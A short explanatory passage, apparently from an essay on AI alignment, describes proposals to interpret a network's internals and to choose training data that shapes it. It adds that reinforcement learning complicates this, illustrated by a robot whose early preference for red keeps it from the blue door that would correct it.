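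They propose learning to read a network's internal structure and choosing data that will produce the structure designers want. They expect reinforcement learning to make both harder, because an agent's actions determine which data it learns from next. For instance, if the robot learned as it explored, an early preference for red could keep it from ever reaching the blue door that would have corrected it.
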